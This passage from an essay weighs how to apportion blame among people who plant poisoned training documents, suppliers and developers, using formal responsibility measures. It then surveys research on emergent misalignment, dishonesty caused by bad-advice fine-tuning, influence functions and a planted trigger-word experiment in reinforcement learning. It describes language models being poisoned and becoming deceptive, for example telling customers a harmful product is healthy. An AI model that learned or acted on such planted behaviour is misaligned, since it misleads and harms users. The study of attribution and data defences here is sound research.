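Planting more documents lowers each one's degree of responsibility. If the output requires at least 250 planted documents and there are 500, then 250 others must be removed before any one becomes decisive, so each has degree 1/251. With 1,000 documents the degree falls to 1/751, and with exactly 250 it is 1. Halpern considers a version in which the degree halves with every change needed. Each of the 500 documents would then have a degree of 1/2²⁵⁰, a decimal with 75 zeros after the point, which is hard to distinguish from no responsibility.

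The measure also doesn't account for how many others were equally decisive. Chockler and Halpern compare the only voter in a 1–0 election with one of the winning voters in a 100–99 election. Both have degree 1, although the voter in the larger election could reasonably feel that responsibility was more widely spread. Similarly, if 250 planted documents are needed and exactly 250 are present, each has the same degree of responsibility as a single document would if one were enough.

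### Documents or people

Nobody blames a document, so the next step is to count people. Suppose Anna and Ben independently plant documents that would teach a model the same behaviour. Their degrees depend on how many each plants and on what counts as one cause:

| Documents planted | Degree of each person | Degree of each document |
|---|---|---|
| Anna 125, Ben 125 | Anna 1, Ben 1 | 1 |
| Anna 250, Ben 250 | Anna 1/2, Ben 1/2 | 1/251 |
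| Anna 400, Ben 100 | Anna 1, Ben 0 | 1/251 |

When each person plants 125 documents, both contributions are necessary, and each person's degree of responsibility is 1. When each plants twice as many, either person's documents would have been enough, and each person's degree falls to 1/2. That makes some sense as a measure of how much depended on each of them, but it would be a strange way to assign guilt. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge a similar conflict with American tort law, under which a wrongdoer's responsibility does not usually shrink just because someone else also caused the injury.

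The last row is more troubling. If people are the units, Ben is not a cause, because Anna's 400 documents are enough without his, and his 100 would not be enough without hers. If documents are the units, each of Ben's is a cause, with the same degree of responsibility as each of Anna's. It is therefore true both that Ben made no difference and that he supplied 100 of the causes.

Halpern thinks the choice should depend on what people could have done. He discusses a case from Wright in which one defendant discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to cause injury. If the larger polluter could only press a switch that released all 15 units or none, the smaller discharge is not a cause. If the larger polluter could have released any amount, the smaller discharge is a cause, because it would have been decisive if the larger polluter had released, say, 4 units.

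By this reasoning, Ben becomes a cause if Anna could have planted fewer documents. If she had planted 200, his 100 would have been decisive. Only Anna's number has to change, so Ben's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Halpern also suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make someone decisive. Anna could have planted any number from 0 to 399 instead of 400, and Ben's documents would have been decisive if she had planted between 150 and 249. That is 100 of the 400 possibilities, so his degree would be 1/4, which seems fairer than 0 or 1/2.

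Halpern's principle is reasonable for describing causes but odd for assigning blame, because it makes Ben's responsibility depend on whether Anna could have chosen a smaller number, which has nothing to do with what Ben did, knew or intended. If a program she couldn't adjust had posted all 400 documents at once, his responsibility would return to 0.

Giving larger contributions more weight doesn't solve the problem either. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can hold no more than 999 pounds and collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and someone else adds 100. They feel that the person who dumped more should bear more responsibility, and propose dividing the weight of a contribution by that weight plus the weight of whatever else must change to make the contribution decisive. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so nothing else must change,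 and the formula gives both people a degree of 1. (They put the unweighted degrees at 1/2 each, which appears to be a slip.) The weights would matter only when a contribution was not already decisive.

The choice of units also matters inside an organisation. If a company has ten employees plant 50 documents each, the company has degree 1. Each employee has degree 1/6, because five colleagues must drop out before any one employee becomes decisive. If 50 employees plant ten documents each, each employee's degree falls to 1/26. The company could make every employee's degree as small as it liked by dividing the same plan among more people, without changing the result. Small units are useful for finding people like Ben, whose contribution is hidden by a larger one. They are a poor basis for deciding how much blame each person deserves, because how badly someone behaved depends little on how many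 others did the same thing.

### What each contributor had reason to expect

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility by considering what someone believed before acting. The degree of blame is the person's expected degree of responsibility, which is the average of their degrees of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by the probability they gave each situation.

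This is where the figure of one tenth for each of the ten marksmen in the firing squad comes from. A marksman's degree of responsibility would be 1 if he had the live bullet and 0 if he did not, so his degree of blame is

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

A marksman who was wrongly certain he had the live bullet would have a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0.

Ben could be in a similar position if he knew that somebody else was planting documents and thought there was a 3/10 chance that the other person had planted between 150 and 249. He thought his 100 documents would make a difference only in that range, because with fewer they wouldn't be enough and with more they wouldn't be needed. His degree of blame is then 3/10, even with people as the units, and it doesn't change when he learns that Anna planted 400. His belief that his documents might make a difference is a better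 reason to blame him than the fact that each of them can be called a cause.

Now suppose Anna plants 250 documents alone. A data collector copies them from the web along with millions of other pages, and a developer trains a model on the collection without checking it. If nobody else would have copied those pages, and a check would have found them, then the planting, the copying and the unchecked training were all necessary. All three contributors have degree of responsibility 1, although their degrees of blame can be very different.

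Anna knew that 250 documents would be enough. If she thought there was a 60% chance that they would end up in a model's training data, her degree of blame is 0.6. It is lower than 1 only because she doubted that her plan would work, and that doubt hardly excuses her. Chockler and Halpern recognise that a moral judgment must also consider intentions and possible alternative actions, which their definitions leave out.

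The collector had no reason to suspect those pages and gave no weight to the possibility that they would corrupt a model, so the collector's degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern reason the same way about a child who pokes a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father. The child has degree of responsibility 1 but may well have degree of blame 0.

The developer's degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the calculation. If the developer never considered planted documents, the degree of blame based on the developer's actual beliefs is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who did not know that his drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. They imagine a lawyer arguing that he should have known, and should therefore have measured the patient's blood pressure. If the calculation uses what that test would have shown, the doctor's degree of blame is high.

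In the developer's case, "should have known" can mean two things. It can refer to the probability that a careful developer would have assigned to such documents, perhaps 10%, which would give a degree of blame of about 0.1. It can also refer to what a careful developer would have found by checking the data, and training on the documents after finding them would give a degree of blame close to 1. Chockler and Halpern use the result of the test in the doctor's case, and the same approach seems right for a developer who had a duty to check. Whether the developer had that duty depends partly on the date, because before Souly and colleagues published their results, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. A developer with a very large training set therefore had some reason to think that a few hundred documents couldn't matter.

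Halpern suggests that actual beliefs matter more for judging intent, and that what someone should have believed may matter more for liability. Actual beliefs are also easier to hide, since companies sometimes delete emails or avoid keeping records. A rule based only on actual beliefs would give developers a reason not to look for problems, besides the fear of lawsuits that Ramakrishnan describes. A rule based on what developers should have believed avoids this, but someone has to decide which checks were reasonable and what they would have found.

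A third possibility is to use what people know after the event. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs $300, so before anyone is ill the expected cost of the spraying is $30. Once Glenn has caught a cold, there is a 1/3 chance that he would have escaped it without the spraying, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributed to him is $100. That may be a sensible way to calculate compensation, but it is less suitable for blame, because Glenn's illness did not make Joe's choice any worse. According to Hart and Honoré, different legal theories have used all three kinds of knowledge.

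### If it would have happened anyway

A supplier of false documents might say that the model would have learned the same falsehood from someone else. Whether this is a good excuse depends on whether the supplier was supposed to avoid making the falsehood more likely or to avoid being one of its causes.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure how much an action raised the probability of the outcome. For an action a and an alternative b, the difference is

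δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b)).

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost more. If K is a number larger than the cost of any available action, the degree of blameworthiness relative to b is

δ × (K − extra cost of b)/K.

The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative. Suppose that checking the data would have cut the chance of a corrupted model from 10% to 1%, so δ is 0.09. If the extra cost of checking was a tenth of K, the developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.081. The adjustment for cost explains why we don't usually blame someone for refusing to give up their life to save another person's. Choosing K is a matter of judgment, and with a smaller K, the same cost reduces blame more.

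Like Chockler and Halpern, they allow the calculation to use probabilities other than the person's own. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but his estimate is the wrong probability to use when judging him.

Their measure assigns no blame when everyone is certain that the harm will happen anyway. Suppose Anna and Ben each plant 250 documents, and each is certain that the other will do the same. Neither raises the probability of the outcome, so both have a degree of blameworthiness of 0, although together they corrupted the model for no good reason.

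Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence in one case. If someone votes for a candidate whom the army would certainly install anyway, they think it reasonable to give the voter a degree of 0 for the result. They add that nobody could be certain the army would succeed. That is a fair point about elections and probably about training data, but it only raises the degree from 0 to a very small number. They are less comfortable with the result for a group of fishermen who all overfish because each justifiably expects the others to. Each fisherman's degree may be far below an equal share, yet the group could easily have avoided the collapse of the fish stocks. They suggest judging the group as if it were a single agent. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) defines a degree of blameworthiness for groups and then divides it among the members with the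 Shapley value.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, ask instead whether someone could have avoided being a cause. A person is responsible if their action was a NESS cause of the outcome and a reasonable alternative had a higher "avoidance potential", the number of realistic combinations of other people's actions in which the person would not have been a cause. In their example, two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and one would have fired whatever happened. The other could not have saved the victim, but he is still responsible because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing. Anna and Ben are both responsible for the same reason.

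The alternative has to be reasonable, so Braham and van Hees don't blame a driver who hands over his car to an armed carjacker, even if the carjacker then uses it to rob a bank. They also assume that people know everything relevant except what others will do. That assumption holds for Anna and Ben, but not for a data collector who doesn't know the documents exist.

Beckers shows that avoiding being a cause can be the wrong aim. In one example, two switches control a bomb with three detonators. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1. He turns on switch 2, which raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. His colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes.

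The assassin is obviously responsible, but Braham and van Hees's condition implies that he is not, because he chose the action least likely to make him a cause. If switch 1 had been on, leaving switch 2 off would have allowed two detonators to work, and his inaction would have been a cause of the explosion through one of them. Turning on switch 2 would have disabled that detonator, and the other would have exploded the bomb without his help. His chance of being a cause was therefore 40% if he turned on switch 2 and 60% if he did not.

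Beckers combines the two approaches and gives priority to the probability of the outcome. A person is responsible if their action caused the outcome, by the counterfactual NESS test, and they believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made them less likely to cause it. The assassin at switch 2 is responsible because he made the explosion more likely. Anna and Ben are responsible because each could have avoided causing a result they couldn't prevent.

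To turn this into a degree, Beckers compares the action a with the best alternative, b. Among the actions that make the outcome least likely, b is the one least likely to cause it. The degree of responsibility is then

d = [P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b)] + α × max(0, P(a causes outcome) − P(b causes outcome)),

where α is the importance of avoiding being a cause compared with avoiding the outcome. If the person is not responsible at all, d is 0.

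The methods give these results if both Anna and Ben plant 250 documents, ignoring costs:

| Anna's estimate of the chance that Ben will plant 250 | Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness | Braham and van Hees | Beckers's degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | responsible | 1 + α |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | responsible | 1/2 + α |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | responsible | α |

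Anna's degree of responsibility, as Beckers defines it, falls as she becomes more confident that Ben will act, but it never reaches 0 as long as α is positive. He cites experiments that fit this pattern. When either of two people's actions would have been enough to cause the outcome, participants held someone who acted as usual more responsible than someone who acted out of character. The person acting out of character could have expected the other to cause it anyway.

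Only his condition handles both the bomb and the redundant planters correctly. But he doesn't say how large α should be, and when the harm was certain anyway, α alone determines the degree of responsibility. The condition also inherits the problem of units, because it applies only to people who were causes. If Ben plants 100 documents alongside Anna's 400 and people are the units, his degree of responsibility is 0, even if he fully expected his documents to be decisive.

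## Bad-advice training sets and influence scores for single examples

In the calculations about Anna and Ben, any 250 planted documents had the same effect as any other 250. Most training examples aren't interchangeable in this way. Two equally bad pieces of advice can change a model by very different amounts, and counting documents doesn't measure that difference. Training-data attribution is meant to estimate each example's effect separately, and researchers have recently tried it on training sets in which every example is bad.

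### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models on insecure computer code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Other teams have since produced it with incorrect medical advice and with examples of reward hacking, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues recount in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). Harmless versions of the same training sets do not have a comparable effect, so the extra training alone does not explain it. The models also did not become broadly misaligned when the researchers told them that the insecure code was for teaching. One possible explanation is that a model already has an internal representation of a malicious character from its earlier training, and that bad examples strengthen it.

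Studies of emergent misalignment usually have a second model judge how harmful the answers are, which measures deception only approximately. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured dishonesty directly with the MASK benchmark, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to say something else. In one of their examples, a model that knows a product contains harmful substances tells customers the product is healthy. This is close to a deceptive output, although the test involved no real customers.

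Hu and colleagues mixed incorrect medical advice into a set of ordinary instructions and trained two fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the mixture. When bad advice made up 1% of the mixture, Qwen's honesty score was 25% lower than before the training and more than 30% lower than that of a copy trained only on the ordinary instructions. Llama's score fell by only 8%. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those tests would not have noticed the drop in honesty.

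The results were less regular on a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, which counts answers that contradict what the model concluded in its reasoning. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% after training on ordinary instructions alone. It was 23.5% with 20% bad advice, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rate rose more steadily, from 18.9% to 22.8% with 2% bad advice and 26.3% with 20%.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a similar experiment on four larger models. With 1% bad medical advice, the dishonesty rate rose by about 30 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and about 24 for Seed-OSS-36B, and larger shares of bad advice raised the rate further. These increases are relative to each model before any extra training, so the ordinary instructions may account for some of the rise.

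People who rate answers can have the same kind of effect as people who write them. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama on the conversations that simulated therapy patients had rated most highly after taking part in them, much as OpenAI had used thumbs-up clicks for GPT-4o. The deception rate was 27.9% when no patients had biased attitudes, 30.5% when a tenth of them did, 28.8% when a fifth did and 36.5% when all of them did. The dip at a fifth suggests that differences of two or three points may be noise.

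A supplier of 1% of a training set can therefore make some models much less honest. But these experiments measured the combined effect of the bad examples, and a supplier accused of causing a particular falsehood will want to know how much its own examples contributed to it.

### How an influence function works

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight in training. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues scaled it up to large language models in 2023. The influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ is

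I(z) = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

φ has to measure the behaviour as a number, such as how strongly the model tends to give harmful answers. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example's loss. The loss is a number that is high when the model predicts the example's text badly. Its gradient lists how quickly the loss would rise as each of the model's parameters increased. Training pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
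- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian is a table of how sharply the average loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, a small movement would make the model much worse at its other examples, so a single example can't move the parameters far. Where it is almost flat, the same push moves them a long way. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian turns the push into an estimated movement.
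- ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour. It lists how quickly the behaviour would increase with each parameter, so multiplying it by the movement gives the estimated change in behaviour.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is also its prediction. It trains on the examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss for each example is half the squared distance from θ. The best value of θ is the mean, 4. If the behaviour of interest is the prediction itself, its gradient is 1, and the Hessian is also 1. The gradient of the loss for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence is 6. Adding a small weight ε to that example would raise the prediction by about 6ε.

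Removing an example from a set of n is the same as setting ε to −1/n. Here that gives an estimated change of −6/5, or −1.2. The true change is −1.5, because the mean of the other four examples is 2.5. The estimate is wrong because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes in weight, and removing one example in five is not tiny.

An influence score therefore estimates the answer to a but-for question about slightly reducing an example's weight, rather than removing the example. This helps when a behaviour becomes steadily more common as bad examples accumulate, because each example can have a small positive score even if none was necessary. It doesn't help once the behaviour has levelled off, because slightly reducing any one example's weight would then change nothing. Every example would score close to zero, like the two sparks in the forest fire.

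The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues explain in *Concept Influence* (2026), the classical argument needs a strictly convex loss. Neural networks don't have one, and developers often stop training well before the loss stops falling. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the scores work for language models.

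The Hessian is also too large to store or invert, with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it by ignoring interactions between layers. Within a layer, it builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one for the signals that enter the layer and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these two tables have about 17 million entries each and replace a single table of about 280 trillion. EK-FAC then corrects the estimate of how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

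Gradient similarity takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the behaviour and of the example's loss. It treats the parameters as equally easy to move in every direction, regardless of what the model has learned from the other examples. It also ignores the gradients' lengths, so an example with a large gradient gets the same score as one with a small gradient in the same direction.

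### 5,900 pieces of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues used three sets of deliberately wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. Each set had 6,000 examples, 5,900 for training and 100 for evaluation. They ran most of their experiments on OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training, they asked the model 44 questions, ten times each. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and ratings below 3 counted as misaligned. Before training, more than 95% of OLMo's answers counted as aligned.

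These misaligned answers only approximate deceptive outputs. A wrong answer to the question about putting out a pan of burning oil could leave someone with a dangerous false belief, but a sinister answer to the question about what the model would do as ruler of the world need not mislead anyone.

Paulo and colleagues computed the gradient of the behaviour by combining the gradients of many answers, weighting each by how far its rating was above or below the average for the same question. Good and bad answers therefore counted in opposite directions, and anything they had in common, such as being in English, largely cancelled out.

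They then tested the scores by retraining, which means removing chosen examples, training the model again and measuring the change. Chance affects any training run, so they trained 12 models for each condition, using four random starting points and three orderings of the data. The results for career advice were as follows:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
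| Random 20% removed | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% removed | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% removed | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20% removed, according to WildGuard | little change |
| Least harmful 20% removed, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. It correctly labelled all the bad advice as harmful, but its confidence in those labels was a poor guide to which examples contributed most to misalignment. In another experiment, half the advice was good. WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did, but removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest.

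The bad examples heavily overdetermined the misalignment. A random fifth of them could be removed without much effect, and training on a random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set. If any 295 examples had been enough to produce the usual rate of misalignment, and no smaller number had been enough, each of the 5,900 would have had a degree of responsibility of 1/5,606 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

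The examples differed greatly in their effect, which that figure doesn't reflect. The misalignment rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% Paulo and colleagues chose. They also sorted the examples by influence into ten groups of 590 and trained models on each group separately. Compared with a random group of 590, the most influential group raised the rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential group lowered it by about 20. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC, so leaving out the Hessian made surprisingly little difference here.

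Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned to give bad career advice. When Paulo and colleagues trained it on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the share of its career advice that was bad fell from about 95% to just under 80%. When they removed examples and repeated some of the remaining ones to restore the original number, the results hardly changed, so fewer training updates do not explain the effect of removing examples.

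The least influential examples are the hardest to judge. Removing them raised the misalignment rate by almost ten points, so in the full training set they lowered it. But a model trained on them alone still became misaligned. They may be milder than the other examples, harmful enough to make a well-behaved model misaligned but mild enough to dilute the effect of worse examples.

Suppose a supplier sells mildly bad advice to a developer who already has a large stock of terrible advice. The supplier might correctly say that the model would have been worse without its data. This is a poor defence, because the supplier had no reason to expect its data to improve the model, and the same data would have harmed another developer's model. A single but-for comparison can't reflect both the benefit to this model and the harm to another. This is one reason to use Data Shapley, which averages an example's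 effect over many possible training sets.

### What a supplier could have foreseen

Blame also depends on whether people could have recognised the examples that did the most damage. One of the most influential career-advice examples was an answer to someone returning to customer service in Seattle after a break. It recommended claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency and said that Seattle strictly prohibits networking meetups. One of the least influential examples recommended a free beginners' course to a software engineer with 14 years' experience who wanted advanced training in project management.

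These examples suggest that blatant errors matter most, but the evidence is only moderate. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice for how wrong, harmful, subtle and confident it was, and for how vulnerable the person asking seemed. Advice that was overconfident or clearly wrong tended to have higher influence. But choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence scores. They say they have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential.

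Subtle errors can be at least as damaging as severe ones in other training sets. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on insecure code, its deception rate was 31.6% for subtle flaws and 26.8% for severe ones. For medical advice, the rates were 29.4% for subtle errors and 34.5% for severe ones. A supplier that removed only the worst mistakes might therefore leave much of the damage in place, and it is hard to say that the supplier should have known which of the remaining errors would matter.

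### The same example in another model

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Every model became misaligned, and removing the most influential fifth of the examples always left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth. But the most influential examples differed between models.

On the automotive advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On the career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations, so examples that ranked high for one tended to rank low for the other. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since even two training runs of the same model gave correlations of only 0.75 to 0.85.

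At least part of the disagreement between models' scores is real. When Paulo and colleagues filtered the training data of OLMo, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using another model's scores generally had a smaller effect on misalignment than using the trained model's own scores. Even scores from a closely related model were not reliably a good substitute. Filtering Qwen 2.5 7B's training data with scores from the larger Qwen 2.5 14B had only half the effect of filtering it with the 7B model's own scores.

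Suppose a writer sells the same piece of bad advice to two developers. It could be among the most influential training examples for the first developer's model and among the least influential for the second's. If blame followed the influence score, the writer would deserve much blame for one sale and almost none, or even some credit, for the other. Yet the writer did the same thing both times and didn't know enough about either model to predict the difference. Even two training runs of the same model would rank the example somewhat differently.

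Influence scores can still be useful measures of cause when they differ between models, because a cause can have different effects in different circumstances, as a match does on wet and dry wood. But because the score depends on the model, it is closer to Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility than to their degree of blame. To estimate the writer's blame, one would have to average the example's effect over the models that the writer might reasonably have expected people to train on it. A developer is better placed than the writer to know what the example would do, because it can compute scores for its own model before releasing it.

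### Scoring against a concept

An influence function has to be given a behaviour to trace, usually one particular output, such as a false answer that a user received. The scores then tend to be high for training examples that share the output's words, because the gradient depends on what would make those exact words more or less likely. An example with many of the same words changes many of the same parameters, whether or not it taught the model to deceive. Kowal and colleagues point out that a simple keyword search can do about as well as influence methods for tracing facts.

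In one example, a model trained on extreme opinions advised someone who wanted revenge to buy a weapon. Its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When the researchers grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions gave high scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, which had little to do with why the model was encouraging violence.

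Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the output with a concept inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can often find a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a trait, for instance by comparing the activations when the model does and doesn't show it. If v is that direction and a(x) the activations for a text x, the strength of the concept is

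f(x) = v · a(x).

Concept Influence uses the gradient of f as the behaviour gradient and keeps the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the example's loss. It still needs a sample text x, but the exact words matter less. For the answer about revenge, it gave high scores to groups of training data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, which seem much more relevant.

Kowal and colleagues tested the method on training sets that were half harmless and half bad, with the bad half containing extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They used it to find examples that made Qwen2.5-7B more "evil", as rated by another model. On all four sets, removing or keeping the examples it ranked highest changed the trait more than removing or keeping those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. Training on the full set of insecure code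 gave an evil score of about 1%, but training on a small selection of influential examples raised it to around 10%.

Vector Filter, the simplest of the alternative methods tested, scores an example by how active the concept is when the model reads it. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. On a real collection of conversations written by volunteers, a model trained on only the 5% of the data selected with Vector Filter followed instructions as well as one trained on all of it, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. But the method sometimes failed completely when the subject of the training examples was far from the trait, as with the mathematical mistakes.

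Vector Filter is useful for cleaning data, but its more basic defect for dividing blame is that it measures whether an example resembles the concept and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the example. A novelist's portrait of a swindler might score highly for dishonesty yet have no effect on how honestly the model answers questions. Kowal and colleagues also note that the simpler methods ignore the counterfactual effect of removing an example.

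Concept Influence estimates that effect, but someone has to choose the concept. Kowal and colleagues tested evil and sycophancy, and neither is the same as causing false beliefs. Because the scores depend on the direction v, two parties who chose different directions for "deception" could get different rankings from the same model and data. Paulo and colleagues instead reduced the problem of shared wording by averaging over hundreds of answers to many questions. That works for a general tendency but is less suitable for finding where one particular false answer came from.

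### What retraining can confirm

Retraining is the best available check on influence scores, but it works much better for large groups than for single examples. Paulo and colleagues would have had to train 70,800 models to test every career example separately with 12 models each, and the effects would probably still have been too small to detect. Removing the 1,180 most influential examples lowered the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points, an average of roughly 0.004 points per example if their effects add up. With 12 models giving 440 answers each, or 5,280 in total, changing one answer shifts the measured rate by about 0.019 points.

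The retraining results are therefore good evidence that highly ranked examples, as a group, had more effect than low-ranked ones. They cannot confirm the score of any one example, and they provide little information about how examples work in combination, which Paulo and colleagues acknowledge influence functions can't show either. These limits matter less for dividing blame between two companies that each supplied thousands of examples than for judging the person who wrote a single document.

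Another way to check the scores is to plant some harmful examples among harmless ones and see whether a method finds them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with three models. For Llama 2 7B, harmful examples made up an average of 0.1% of the ten examples that classical influence functions ranked highest. The figure was 90.4% for LESS, which compares gradients after adjusting them for the way the model was trained, and 99.6% for the paper's own method, which compares the model's internal activations and their gradients.

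This result tests how well influence functions find harmful examples, which is a different task from measuring those examples' effects. WildGuard would presumably find harmful examples very well, but its ratings were a poor guide to what happened when Paulo and colleagues removed examples. Still, if a method ranks hardly any of the harmful examples near the top, its defenders should have a good explanation for why it ranked other examples there.

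### Which rewarded answer taught it?

All of these experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, attribution would have to measure the contributions of the model's own rewarded answers. OpenAI blamed a new reward signal for the problems with its GPT-4o update, so attribution would be most useful if it worked for reinforcement learning.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B to find out which rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, had caused it. The model learned to reply to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". It first trained on ten examples of the right reply, then went through 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it wrote several answers to each prompt and training favoured those with above-average rewards. During the first 200 steps, some of the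 answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus.

Retraining in an earlier, very similar experiment showed that such answers were a cause of the behaviour. Leaving out the answers with a bonus made the behaviour less common by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs, while leaving out the same number of other answers changed nothing. In the first run, the model still gave the planted reply about 65% of the time without the bonus answers, because of the ten examples it had started with.

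About 9% of all the answers in the main experiment had received the bonus. Nautiyal took the answers that each method ranked highest and counted how many were among them. The table compares the best of the methods that look for the behaviour with a ranking by the size of the gradient alone, which uses no information about the behaviour at all:

| Training run | Best targeted method | Gradient size alone | Chance |
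|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.4% | 42.2% | 9.4% |
| Second | 39.2% | 39.6% | 9.4% |
| Third | 42.1% | 38.5% | 8.6% |

Without the comparison in the third column, results four times better than chance would have looked like a success. In this kind of reinforcement learning, if all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, their gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The bonus created differences in reward, and therefore gradients. The methods identified the steps at which the model was learning something, but not which answers taught it the planted word. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than chance, and none could have, because the recorded gradients combined all the answers in a step.

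Nautiyal therefore also scored answers one at a time, using new answers from a saved copy of each model, and measured how often a method ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. After Nautiyal adjusted for how fluent the answers were, ranking by the gradient's direction was right 49%, 62% and 63% of the time in the three runs, and ranking by its size was right 73%, 52% and 74% of the time. With a fresh set of answers from the second model, the 62% for direction fell to 53%. The results varied so much between runs that someone who had done only one could have reported either that the method worked or that it didn't.

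This single-author study tested one small model and one nonsense word, which does not deceive anyone. Larger models and other kinds of reinforcement learning may behave differently. More hopefully, in all three runs, the gradient for the planted word itself, separated from the rest of the answer, pointed in the right direction. But the experiment should have been an easy case. Nautiyal deliberately concentrated the cause in a few early answers because Blank and colleagues had found the causes of sycophancy too widely spread through the training data to filter out.

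Dividing every score by the size of the gradient is one possible fix, but it can cause other problems. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored 200 training examples, half of which taught a model to refuse harmful requests and half to answer harmless ones. Dividing by gradient size reversed the ranking they expected between the two kinds, so they left the scores undivided. That may well have been the right decision, but they chose the method based on the answer they expected, which would be much less acceptable in a dispute over blame.

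### Choosing the method that suits the claim

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Rankings from different families had little in common. Even within the gradient family, rankings with and without the Hessian were almost uncorrelated, although the two approaches had worked about equally well when Paulo and colleagues removed data.

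Methods can disagree about a whole ranking and still often agree about which of two examples matters more. Schoenegger and Roth tested this by using one method's scores to predict another's choice between pairs of examples. The predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only when both methods came from the same family. They were right less than 65% of the time when the methods came from different families, except when one method used shared words and the other used similarity of meaning. These patterns varied little between models, so a larger sample of models would probably not remove the disagreement.

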